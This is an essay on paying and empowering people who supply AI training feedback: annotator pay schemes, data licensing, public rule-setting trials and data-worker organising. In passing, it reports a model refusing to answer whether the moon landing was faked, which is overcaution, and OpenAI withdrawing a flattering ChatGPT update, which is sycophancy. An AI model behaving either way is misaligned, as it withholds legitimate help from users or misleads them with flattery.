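These checks are good at catching someone who isn't reading. If one letter asks the landlord to fix the boiler and the other is about a parking fine, anyone paying attention will choose the first. But passing doesn't show whether the annotator knows repair law, or gave an honest opinion on the two good letters that came next.

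The choice of checks can also introduce bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues use the pairs that an existing reward model is most confident about. If that model gives longer letters higher scores with high confidence, an annotator who honestly prefers short ones will fail. The researchers suggest having experts screen the list, and a developer should treat that screening as compulsory if anyone's pay depends on the checks.

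Having experts re-judge a sample of ordinary work is unreliable when the choices are close. On the 60–40 letters, a careful annotator and a careful expert, each with their own taste, agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked items per annotator to be reasonably reliable. A company that could pay for that much checking might as well have the experts do the annotation.

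They propose showing the same person the same pair twice. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, the comparison is now 95% against 50%, and nobody loses money for having unusual taste. This is a much better idea for preferences, but it has weaknesses:

- **Lazy people can be consistent.** The calculation assumes that careless answers are coin flips. Some of the careless workers on the Brexit posts followed a fixed strategy instead, and someone who always picks the shorter letter without reading either would pass perfectly.
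- **Careful people can be inconsistent.** Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Many preferences between unfamiliar texts may be too weak to survive a second look, however hard the person tries.
- **Removing inconsistent people changes the result.** In two datasets, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

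The last finding means that a quality filter can decide contested questions without anyone intending it, though the finding doesn't show which verdict was right. Letting annotators mark a pair as too close to call would help, provided they earn the same for that answer as for choosing one of the two.

If a company pays a bonus, it should rise gradually with the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that as the number of checks increases, the loss from not being able to see effort directly shrinks faster under a gradual bonus than under an all-or-nothing one. With four times as many checks, the loss falls to about a quarter with a gradual bonus, compared with slightly less than half with an all-or-nothing one. A gradual bonus is also kinder, because nobody loses a week's bonus over one answer.

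### When a machine has already suggested the answer

Annotators increasingly check a model's answer instead of starting from scratch. This undermines payment for accuracy, because the payment needed to make careful checking worthwhile rises as the model improves. Suppose checking an answer properly takes 5 cents' worth of an annotator's time. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so the payment for a correct answer must be at least 50 cents to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the payment must be at least $5.

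Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment based only on accuracy avoids this problem. Known-answer checks and agreement bonuses have the same problem, because an annotator who accepts nearly perfect suggestions will pass the checks and earn the bonuses.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the company deliberately shows a wrong suggestion in 5% of tasks and pays a little over $1 for each one caught, checking earns slightly more than 5 cents a task on average, however good the AI model is. The annotators in their theoretical model know how often this happens, so the scheme doesn't depend on secrecy. But the planted errors must look like real ones, and the task must have a correct answer. The scheme would therefore work for dates or doses, but it can't show whether someone's preference for the short letter was sincere.

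A developer collecting preference data should pay contributors for their time, use questions with known answers to catch people who aren't reading, and not let disagreement on contested pairs affect pay.

### Whether payment spoils the work

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that when pay becomes the main reason for doing something, people stop doing it for its own sake. Platforms also cut the work into tiny repetitive tasks to get more of it faster, which disconnects people from its purpose. Quality falls, so platforms add incentives and tighten control, and workers respond by finding shortcuts, such as getting a chatbot to do the task.

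The paper has no experiment of its own. It relies partly on a 1973 study of preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time than the others, and their pictures were rated slightly lower. The paper's other main evidence is the excellent material that unpaid people produce on Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source projects.

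I think this is a weak argument against paying annotators. The children already enjoyed what they were doing and didn't have to support themselves. People who edit Wikipedia choose their subjects and hours, and get their income elsewhere. I doubt many of them would rank 200 pairs of letters about boilers for pleasure. Santy and colleagues also cite several studies linking higher pay to more effort and better work.

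The argument about speed is much stronger, because many US data workers complain that they have too little time to be accurate. But a company can fix that by giving them more time, without cutting anyone's wage.

Santy and colleagues accept that contributors deserve fair compensation. They suggest paying afterwards, as recognition, so that people don't do the work for the money. But the payment can be a surprise only once, because people will expect it after that. Until then, contributors can't budget for rent with money they don't know is coming.

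The worry that payment makes people careless applies more to volunteer voters. Someone who compares models out of curiosity might well vote more carelessly if paid 12 cents a vote. But a company that sells the results can't count on volunteers' goodwill either. Some Stack Overflow users deleted or altered their posts when they learned that other people were profiting from those posts through AI.

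### Royalties, credits and the example of content licensing

A royalty gives contributors a percentage of the model's revenue, so developers owe nothing until there is revenue to share. Kandpal and Raffel favour exploring royalties because most developers could not afford to pay upfront for training text. Even at the very low wage they assumed, the text would have cost eight of the ten companies they examined over 10% of annual revenue, and three of them more than their entire revenue. A rule requiring upfront payment could leave only the richest companies able to train models.

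Royalties also move the risk to the contributor. Suppose an annotator can take $100 for a day's work, or a royalty with a one in ten chance of paying $2,000. The royalty is worth $200 on average, but it pays nothing nine times out of ten. A lawyer with savings might take it, but someone in Grace's position can't. Royalties make sense on top of a wage, and only if the contract gives a share of revenue rather than profit, since a fast-growing company may not report a profit for years. The contract should also specify whether the royalty covers successor models.

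Content licensing shows how such deals turn out in practice, although articles and songs differ from preference comparisons. Only 7 of the 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators. Those that did tended to involve something easy to count. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with authors, and independent musicians got between €0.30 and €2 a track. *Le Monde*'s journalists receive 25% of its AI revenue, a share they won through their union.

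Feedback is harder to count than books because one click among millions has no author or title attached. Methods for valuing individual examples still require too much computation or are too rough to use as a basis for payments. These problems favour simple rules such as equal shares, even though they underpay the person whose one expert correction mattered.

News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth over $250 million across five years, also includes substantial credits for OpenAI's services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a publisher which builds its systems around such credits will find it expensive to leave. An ordinary user has less at stake, and a free month in return for detailed feedback could be a fair swap. The company should still value that month at what it costs to provide, which may be far below the advertised price.

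### How paying creators can cost them customers

Payment can also change what contributors sell elsewhere. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, where two creators, one better than the other, sell pictures. The platform also sells AI pictures made by a model trained on their work. It sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for the AI's. Staying on the platform costs the creators something, and if they leave, they take their training data with them.

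If the platform doesn't pay for data, creators earn only from their own sales, so it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that they don't leave. If it does pay, it shares part of its AI revenue equally between the creators who contribute data. The weaker creator will then stay for that money alone, and the platform no longer needs to protect their sales. It raises the price of the creators' pictures, and most customers switch to the AI.

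The paper's formulas give these results for one of its examples, in which creators get 30% of the relevant revenue. Amounts of money are in the model's units, and creators' income is before subtracting their costs.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI pictures | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers buying from the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
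| Customers buying from the better creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers buying from the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Better creator's income | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Platform's profit | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The AI is no better or cheaper in the second column. The weaker creator loses every customer but earns about 15 times as much. Customers as a group are worse off because the creators' pictures cost more. The platform also earns less in this example, so it would pay for data only if a law required it.

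Payment works if the creators wanted income, but it backfires if they wanted people to keep buying their pictures, leaving them dependent on a single company for everything they earn.

The result holds only if creators can withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if the platform keeps permanent rights, it has less reason to protect creators' sales, even when it doesn't pay them. They also assume only two creators and a common price. Splitting the money by quality would shift income to the better creator without bringing back the weaker one's customers. If the weaker creator's data added little to the AI, their share could be too small to keep them.

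Most people who give feedback have no sales to lose, so the model hardly applies to the tenant. It applies better to the housing adviser, who grades a chatbot's legal answers and also charges people for advice. But the adviser can't remove past judgements from the trained chatbot, so the chatbot company never had much reason to protect the adviser's business. If clients will move to the chatbot anyway, the adviser is better off having been paid for the grading.

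### A dividend for Arena's voters

An equal dividend avoids having to value each person's contribution. If Arena set aside 10% of its $100 million annualized revenue and spread it equally over all 82 million votes, the fund would be $10 million, or about 12 cents a vote. Someone who had voted 50 times would get about $6.

Distributing the money could use up much of it. Arena doesn't publish how many people have voted, but suppose there were 4 million, owed $2.50 each on average. If each transfer costs 50 cents and each identity check costs $1, these costs would take $6 million of the $10 million owed. A minimum payout of $10 would avoid most of them, but only people with at least 82 votes would receive anything.

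The identity check is hard to drop because it guards against fake accounts. A program that cast 1,000 votes a day at 12 cents each would earn about $120 a day. Every fake vote would also take money from real voters, use up Arena's computing budget and make the rankings less reliable. Paying per person instead of per vote would stop people from voting endlessly, but they could still create fake accounts. Arena could avoid attracting new fake accounts by paying only for votes cast before it announced the scheme, but it could do this only once.

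A **collective fund** would keep the $10 million together and spend it on something voters share, such as independent audits of the rankings or a public dataset with private details removed. Nobody would have to identify and pay millions of people. The fund also fits the strongest version of the voters' claim, that they are owed something as a group but very little individually.

The money could do more if it went to annotators. For a year, $10 million would raise the pay of about 1,350 full-time annotators from Grace's $1.31 an hour to $5. Voters might reasonably reply that they didn't earn the money for somebody else's employees, and that the annotators' own clients should pay for the raise. Voters would also gain nothing if Arena used the fund for audits it would have bought anyway, so the fund's accounts should show what the company spent on the same things before.

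I would still choose the fund over the dividend when millions of people are each owed a few dollars. I wouldn't choose it for annotators, because they need wages, and a fund makes it easy to avoid paying those wages.

### Giving the data away

Contributors can also benefit if everyone can use the data. The best-known attempt at this is OpenAssistant, a 2023 project in which more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers wrote and rated conversations for training a chatbot, about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. The organisers released the results openly, so anyone could check what became of the contributions. Kandpal and Raffel cite the project as an example of opt-in collection, where people know beforehand that their contributions will train models.

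More recent open feedback data has come from different kinds of projects. Arena publishes a small part of the data its voters produce for the company. The 2026 dataset Community Alignment uses representative samples, so it is better evidence of what people want than data from OpenAssistant's self-selected volunteers. However, the people sampled don't run the project.

The largest firms can also download open data, and they may gain the most from it. If a dataset raised every developer's revenue by 1%, a company earning $10 billion would gain $100 million and a start-up earning $1 million would gain $10,000. But large firms already have plenty of feedback, so the same data should improve their models less. If it raised the large company's revenue by only 0.001% and the start-up's by 20%, the large company would gain $100,000 and the start-up $200,000. Open data helps small developers most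 when it includes what they lack and large firms already have, such as everyday questions from ordinary users.

Giving data away can also hurt people who sell similar work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that public datasets hold down prices in the commercial market. If volunteers give away good comparisons, annotators who make the same kind of comparison for a living have less bargaining power.

A licence could make the data free for researchers and small developers and charge companies above a certain revenue. It would be hard to enforce, since nobody can tell from a finished model which comparisons trained it. Volunteers who would mind helping a large company for free should hear about this before they contribute, because copies can't be recalled once the data is public.

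## Choosing how to give contributors a say in decisions

A tenants' union that wants a chatbot to discuss withholding rent is asking for a say in the rule on that topic, not for money. A say could mean anything from a suggestion box to a veto. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about US city planning, ranked forms of public participation on an eight-rung ladder by how much power they gave residents. Four levels are enough to judge a feedback arrangement.

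| Level | What the company does about the rent rule |
|---|---|
| **Informed** | Publishes the rule and explains it |
| **Consulted** | Asks the union's members what they think, then decides alone |
| **Sharing the decision** | Needs the agreement of a panel of contributors to keep or change the rule |
| **Holding the decision** | Carries out whatever the panel decides |

The bottom of Arnstein's ladder of participation is for exercises that try to change the participants instead of the plan. These still happen, as Ajmani and colleagues show by citing a review of participatory AI projects, which found that numerous teams tried to "fix" people's opinions.

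An assessor can find the real level of an arrangement with four questions:

1. **Who sets the question?** If the company asks only how politely the chatbot should refuse, the union can't object to the refusal.
2. **Who sees the results?** Participants can't tell whether the company ignored them if only the company has the data.
3. **Must the developer answer?** A promise to "consider" the results doesn't oblige it to explain anything.
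4. **Can participants reject the plan?** If they can't, they have been consulted at most, however long the meetings were.

### What became of the public's rules

In the most complete trial, reported in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) worked with Anthropic to train a model on rules from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave before they could add their own.

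Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275. Most of the cuts were routine, such as duplicates and nonsense, but the researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on written principles couldn't give the model that ability. The training method therefore limited which proposals counted, even though participants could propose anything.

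To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement like this:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. It scores 0.665 and fails, although about 86% of all participants agree with it. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% in each to pass.

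*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is partly fair, because a minority too small or scattered to form one of the two groups gets no special protection. But the method also drops any rule that divides the groups, so it has least to offer on contested questions, where people most want a say.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their written principles, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's. The two sets overlapped by roughly half, and the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

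The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well on general knowledge and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because the public had asked for impartiality and so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

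Human raters found little difference in helpfulness and a small difference in safety, but the paper labels the safety score "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it's unclear which model they rated safer. The raters were annotators from Surge, paid at least $15.50 an hour. They judged the finished models but had no part in writing the rules.

The public's model was for research, but Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

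OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it kept the decision about whether to use the results. Its own study, *Collective alignment* (2025), recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, and OpenAI compared the two rankings. The participants didn't review the Spec itself.

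They agreed about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI chose the prompts and had already trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals. OpenAI reviewed these internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the proposals it held back included tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI had reasons for caution, since participants judged single answers without considering mass political persuasion or children's safety. But it never showed participants the final proposals, so they could not object if it had misread their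 views.

OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can't override those rules but can change many defaults. The public therefore has most influence over the rules that individuals already have some power to change. The same account describes public feedback as one of several inputs. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final version, so outsiders are still at the level of consultation.

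Meta's Community Forums gave people more time to talk. In its 2023 forum on generative AI, held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US discussed how chatbots should treat users. Polling people before and after a discussion shows which views they keep after hearing the other side, which OpenAI's rankings can't show. However, Meta could consider the survey results but was not bound by them.

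Google DeepMind's trial was much smaller but more in-depth. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 44 Americans from four demographic groups: women, and Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. Participants received $150 for a half-hour survey and a 90-minute discussion of sample conversations. In one sample, a chatbot told someone from rural Southeast Asia that five years as a software engineer made them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant objected that this answer, based on very little evidence, could put someone off higher education.

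The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules. About 21% of the entries in their classification concerned impartiality, compared with none for the rules Anthropic had published for Claude. But participants did not write the rules or have to agree on them. The researchers also left for later work the question of how to use the rules in a model. They acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory.

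### What participants weren't asked

All these trials were about how a model answers, not whether the company should build a product, who should own the model, or how to divide the revenue. The tenants' union might win a better rule on rent and then find that the company had sold the same model to letting agents for screening tenants.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that even careful discussion of rules for a model's answers won't fundamentally change the balance of power between companies and the public. They want lasting arrangements for discussing what the models are for. Huang and colleagues concede part of this, saying that their method doesn't cover governance decisions and could distract from work that does.

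A company can also use a trial to make its decisions look more popular than they are. Nobody asked OpenAI's participants whether they endorsed the company, but "People agreed with 80% of our rules" sounds like an endorsement. An assessor should compare the date of a consultation with when the company committed money or announced a launch. If the commitment came first, participants were probably discussing only details.

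Developers have four good arguments for keeping some control.

**Expertise** is the most obvious reason to limit contributors' say. Bergman and colleagues' legal and human rights reviewers found tensions between the community's rules and other standards, and the rules did not mention human rights. But knowledge of medicine or discrimination law doesn't help anyone decide whether a company should train on the conversation attached to a complaint, so expertise justifies giving experts the last word only on some questions.

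A panel that meets once a month is too slow for an emergency, but the company can act first and let the panel review the decision afterwards. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update within three days.

The company remains legally responsible for decisions its contributors vote on, since a court won't accept a panel's vote as a defence, so it needs the power to refuse anything unlawful. Most disputes about tone or political balance don't raise legal questions, so this veto can be narrow, and the company can publish its reasons for using it.

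The hardest objection to giving contributors a say is that their decisions also affect people who never take part. Users might vote for a chatbot that helps tenants exaggerate the damp in their flats, and the landlords would have no vote. The trials excluded people too, since Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who hadn't heard of generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. This is a good reason not to hand decisions to whichever users are keenest, but a poor one for leaving everything to the company, because the landlords have no vote there either. A randomly chosen panel, with seats for people whom the chatbot affects indirectly, deals with much of the problem.

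### Letting annotators question the instructions

Annotators apply the instructions all day, so they know things about them that no public survey would reveal. For example, an annotator told to prefer concise answers may notice that the shorter of two letters leaves out the deadline for repairs. On many platforms, the annotator can only follow the rule or risk a low score.

A better form would ask which letter the policy favours and which one the annotator would choose. If 90% say the policy favours the short letter but 55% would choose the thorough one, the company learns that many annotators disagree with its policy. With a single question, it would have seen 90% support for short letters. The form also needs a button that lets annotators report a bad instruction and sends the example to whoever wrote the guideline. Annotators should be paid for the time they spend using it, and using it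 should not lower their scores.

Contributors also need to know what the work is for. A former annotator interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues stopped partway through tagging photos of border crossings after realising that the results might be used for a purpose they disagreed with. Another interviewee, who labels therapy sessions, can turn down a session that is too distressing and get a different one. This gives the annotator some control over the work without a committee.

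In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) let annotators rewrite the categories they used. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part in the project, which studied news coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Many were journalists or activists. The researchers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices, and participants worked in small groups to try it on real articles.

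The participants added a category for passive sentences that excuse the killer, and asked to label photographs as well as text. They also found that the English example "passionate outburst" had been translated as "crimen pasional", a phrase Spanish speakers have long used to excuse such murders. They disagreed about whether articles should give the exact location of a crime, since norms differ between countries. The researchers gave up on using one list for everybody and held separate workshops in Spanish and English.

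They came to aim for what they call "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for a particular purpose and place. This worked better among the Spanish speakers, who mostly came from Latin America, than among the English speakers, who came from all over the world. Nearly everyone shared feminist commitments, so a panel with opposing interests, such as landlords and tenants, would probably find it harder to agree.

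| Stage | Payment |
|---|---|
| Introductory workshop, 50 people | Nothing |
| Preparatory meeting and two-hour workshop | $60, or $100 for people who led a group |
| Labelling articles at home, 28 people | $40, plus $50 to $150 for those who labelled at least five |

The researchers chose a base payment because they didn't want to reward only output. Someone who labelled one article received $40, which was generous. Someone who labelled 60 received at most $190, or $3.17 an article. If each article took 15 minutes, that is at most $12.67 an hour for labelling distressing material.

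The paper thanks participants by name but doesn't list them as authors. In a survey, some also asked for training, mentoring and public recognition. Participants shared decisions about the categories but were only informed about their pay. The researchers considered consulting them about pay and decided against it, partly because budgets and university rules left little to decide. They didn't announce the amounts when the labelling began, and some payments arrived late.

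Participation also took a lot of time. Gao and colleagues say that work a small team could outsource and finish in a week might take months. Only 28 people went on to label articles at home. But the researchers don't regard this as a failure, because repeated meetings about violence are a burden too. Contributors should be able to join for one decision and skip the next.

One participant suggested that the discussions might improve reporting enough to make the AI tool unnecessary. Unlike most companies with a launch date, the project allowed for that conclusion.

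### What gets in the practitioners' way

Some developers want to share more control but find it hard. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people, about half of them researchers or developers, so these accounts illustrate the obstacles but don't show how common they are.

The time needed for consultation came up repeatedly. A developer of public-sector tools described long conversations with people who knew the services, just to check the team's assumptions, and wanted longer project schedules. A researcher building tools for farmers consulted them before designing the model and again after they had tried it. The farmers feared disruption, so the researcher brought in agricultural advisers as go-betweens.

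That approach doesn't scale easily to millions of chatbot users. One researcher who trains models on public datasets writes blog posts to tell the people behind the data what is happening. The researcher can't tell whether the posts reach them, and called the effort "hollow". A developer said many teams build models without consent because the rules are unclear. Another interviewee, a researcher and volunteer moderator, thought companies already knew how to ask properly but didn't because "They don't have to."

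A company can publish what it decided and why even when it has too many contributors to interview them all, since one published answer can serve 10,000 people with the same complaint.

### A feedback channel that has to answer

The following design is for a company with a widely used chatbot. It covers written complaints and proposals from users, annotators and people whom the chatbot affects indirectly. It doesn't cover thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, except that the company publishes a monthly count of them and a statement of how it used them.

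| Step | What the contributor gets | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Receipt** | A reference number and a copy of what the company received | Same day | The union sends one statement signed by 400 members |
| **Grouping** | The name and size of the group their complaint joined, and a way to correct it | 14 days after receipt | The company groups it with 700 complaints about refused housing questions |
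| **Decision** | A public answer (change, refuse or postpone) with reasons and the team responsible | 60 days after receipt | The company refuses, because withholding rent can lead to eviction |
| **Appeal** | A review by a panel that had no part in the decision | 45 days after the decision | The panel rules that the chatbot should explain the risk instead of refusing |
| **Follow-up** | Test results from the changed model | Next model release | The company reports how the model handled 50 questions about rent |

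The last step is necessary because changing a written rule may not change the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its training can lag behind the Model Spec.

The panel has seven paid members. Four are users and annotators chosen at random, one represents people who don't use the product but are affected by it, and two are experts. The panel can overturn decisions about default behaviour, so contributors share the decision on those questions. The company can override the panel only on legal or serious safety grounds, and must publish its reason. The panel can only advise on complaints about ownership, revenue or the sale of the model, but these also get a public answer.

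Several other rules prevent predictable abuses:

- **Sending a complaint doesn't permit training on the conversation.** The company has to ask for that separately.
- **Numbers earn an answer, not a victory.** At least 50 people with the same concern, or one credible report of serious harm, trigger a decision. A campaign with 10,000 fake accounts gains nothing beyond a reply.
- **Annotators can complain without their labour platform seeing their names.** Otherwise those who depend on it for their next task will keep quiet.
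- **Details that would help people defeat safeguards stay private.** The panel still sees them.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 written complaints a month. Software sorts them and a person spends one minute checking each. Forty groups need a decision, and four of those decisions go to appeal. Staff cost $80 an hour and panel members receive $50.

| Monthly cost | Hours | Amount |
|---|---|---|
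| Checking the groups | 167 | $13,300 |
| Investigating and writing 40 decisions | 240 | $19,200 |
| Preparing four appeals | 40 | $3,200 |
| Seven panel members, three hours per appeal | 84 | $4,200 |
| Software, model tests and an outside audit | – | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$49,900** |

Under these assumptions, which a company should replace with its own figures, the cost is about $5 a complaint, or $600,000 a year. That is slightly more than the fairly small annotation contract of about $500,000 that Lambert describes. A start-up with 200 complaints, five decisions and one appeal a month would pay about $4,500 before software costs, which is more per complaint but less than a junior employee's salary in many cities.

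The channel is also slow. The union could wait 105 days for a final ruling, and then longer for a model that follows it. A tenant whose rent is due on Friday needs help sooner, so while the dispute continues, the chatbot's refusal should at least include the phone number of a housing advice service.

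## Organising, withholding feedback and using legal rights

A company can decline to build a complaints channel like that one, or build one and ignore the complaints. Contributors then need a way to make the company lose something by ignoring them, which one tenant or annotator can rarely do alone.

### Why scattered contributors bargain badly

Tenants A and B couldn't bargain separately because the developer needed only one of them. Annotators have the same problem, and overstaffing makes it worse. Suppose everyone on a platform works 29 paid hours a week and spends another eight waiting for tasks, which is within the range US data workers report. If a fifth of them walked out for a week, the rest could finish all the work by using the time they normally spend waiting. The strikers would lose a week's pay, and the client might not notice the strike.

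Before they can organise, annotators also have to find one another, and people who work from home under a secrecy agreement may never learn a colleague's name. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, describes an online meeting in November where someone asked how to organise without an existing community. A data worker from Venezuela suggested starting to talk to others and collect information. This is sensible advice, but a broad secrecy agreement can make even the first conversation risky.

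An annotation platform has every worker's name, hours and scores. In July 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights published a white paper on employers that use monitoring software and worker data to identify people who try to organise, and to interfere with them. Annotation platforms hold much of the data needed to do this, but that doesn't show that any of them has done it.

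The main US labour law protects organising by employees but not by independent contractors. Contractors who agree on a minimum rate may even break competition law, which treats each of them as a small business. In the EU, guidelines from 2022 largely remove that risk for self-employed people who work alone through platforms.

Organising is much easier for people who share a building. In May 2026, Meta employees in at least five US offices put up flyers against a programme that collects data on how they use their computers to train AI. By mid-June, more than 1,600 had signed a petition, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). A chatbot user might also object to becoming a source of training data, but would not have the noticeboards and colleagues that helped these employees organise.

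### What organising has achieved so far

Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and against harsh secrecy agreements. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job writing messages for supposed AI sex bots. In February 2026 the association held a large event at the Nairobi Arboretum to sign up members.

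The founders stayed in close contact with a works council in Essen, Germany, according to Data Workers' Inquiry, and the Kenyan organisation Siasa Place supported them from the start. The association gives workers somewhere to seek support and a public voice, but no client has to negotiate with it. The African Content Moderators Union, which workers at Sama helped to form in 2023, has a similar problem when the client denies being their employer.

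In Germany, staff in a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a **works council**, and the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor them. A council could use this power to negotiate over software that scores annotators or times their tasks. Staff at TikTok and at the outsourcing companies Majorel and Telus have elected councils in Germany. A works council can't call a strike, it normally leaves wages to a trade union, and genuinely self-employed annotators can't vote for it.

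Content moderators in Spain have also held their first strikes, and staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes AI training, walked out in January 2026, according to SOMO.

The clearest financial gain is still the pay rise that Appen's US raters won, but they had no way to protect their jobs when Google later ended its contract with Appen.

### The dismissals at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters for Google in May 2025, according to The Nation (2025). Those hired through staffing agencies earned around two thirds as much as their colleagues. A group of raters had joined the Alphabet Workers Union by early 2024, and HR Grapevine (2025) reports that membership grew after a survey on pay.

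The workers' first dispute was over whether they could discuss pay at work. In February 2025 the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organise. Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025) describes a recording in which a manager encourages staff to share memes in the company's chat channels but says that pay and days off are "more of a one-on-one thing". US law protects employees who discuss their pay with each other, even if no union formally represents them.

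That August, more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, in at least two rounds. The two sides give different reasons for the job losses.

The workers say GlobalLogic was silencing them. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that several described an ongoing dispute over pay and conditions. Two filed complaints with the NLRB, alleging that they lost their jobs for speaking up about pay and workers' rights.

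One rater told WIRED that GlobalLogic had given a "ramp-down" of the project as the reason for the firings. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI workers fired as company clamps down on organizing* (2025) reports that Google said it wasn't the employer and that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions.

Automation is a third possible explanation. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was training an AI system to do the rating, in which case the company might have cut the jobs even if no one had organised.

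A list of who lost their jobs would help to settle this. If all 200 came from the 1,400 raters, about one in seven lost their jobs. Among 70 active union members, about ten would then be expected to lose theirs by chance. If 30 had, GlobalLogic would have a lot to explain, unless those members were concentrated on a project that closed. Without such figures, the timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove an allegation as serious as retaliation.

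The raters also had little bargaining power because no union had won the formal right to represent them, so GlobalLogic had no duty to bargain. Even a recognised union might have ended up negotiating with a company that couldn't set the budget. In 2023 the union tried to address this problem for 118 people who worked on Google content through the contractor Accenture. Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023) reports that the union asked the NLRB to name Alphabet, Google's parent, a **joint employer**, meaning a company with enough control over the workers to share their direct employer's legal duties. More than 70% of the group had just learned that they would lose their jobs.

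### Data Workers United

A new network, Data Workers United, is trying to help data workers find one another. More than a hundred people joined its online launch in late November 2026. Dachwitz reports that data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the US and Germany are behind it, together with the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research collective, and Superrr, a Berlin non-profit. Its funding comes from the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam.

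Over the next two years the initiative plans to offer training and contact with colleagues, and to support people organising labour disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

This is a good use of a grant, because someone has to pay for translation, meetings and legal advice before workers can pay dues. But a support network can't sign a wage agreement or call a strike, so the organisations it helps will need their own members and money by the time the grant ends. One way to judge the network in 2028 would be to count how many of these organisations have a binding agreement with a client or platform.

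### What happens when users hold back

Users can hold a **data strike**, withholding data together until a company meets a demand. They can opt out of having their chats used for training, stop rating answers and delete old chats while still using the product. A boycott goes further, because the company also loses their custom. Some campaigners deliberately feed a model false data, which can harm other users and may break the law.

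Researchers have tested data strikes, in which users withhold their data, mostly on recommendation systems. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes by removing users from public film-rating data and measuring how much worse the recommendations became. They concluded that strikes can be effective but involve serious trade-offs for organisers. These results may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot can be trained on one person's feedback to write better for others, whereas a recommender relies on data about each person's taste.

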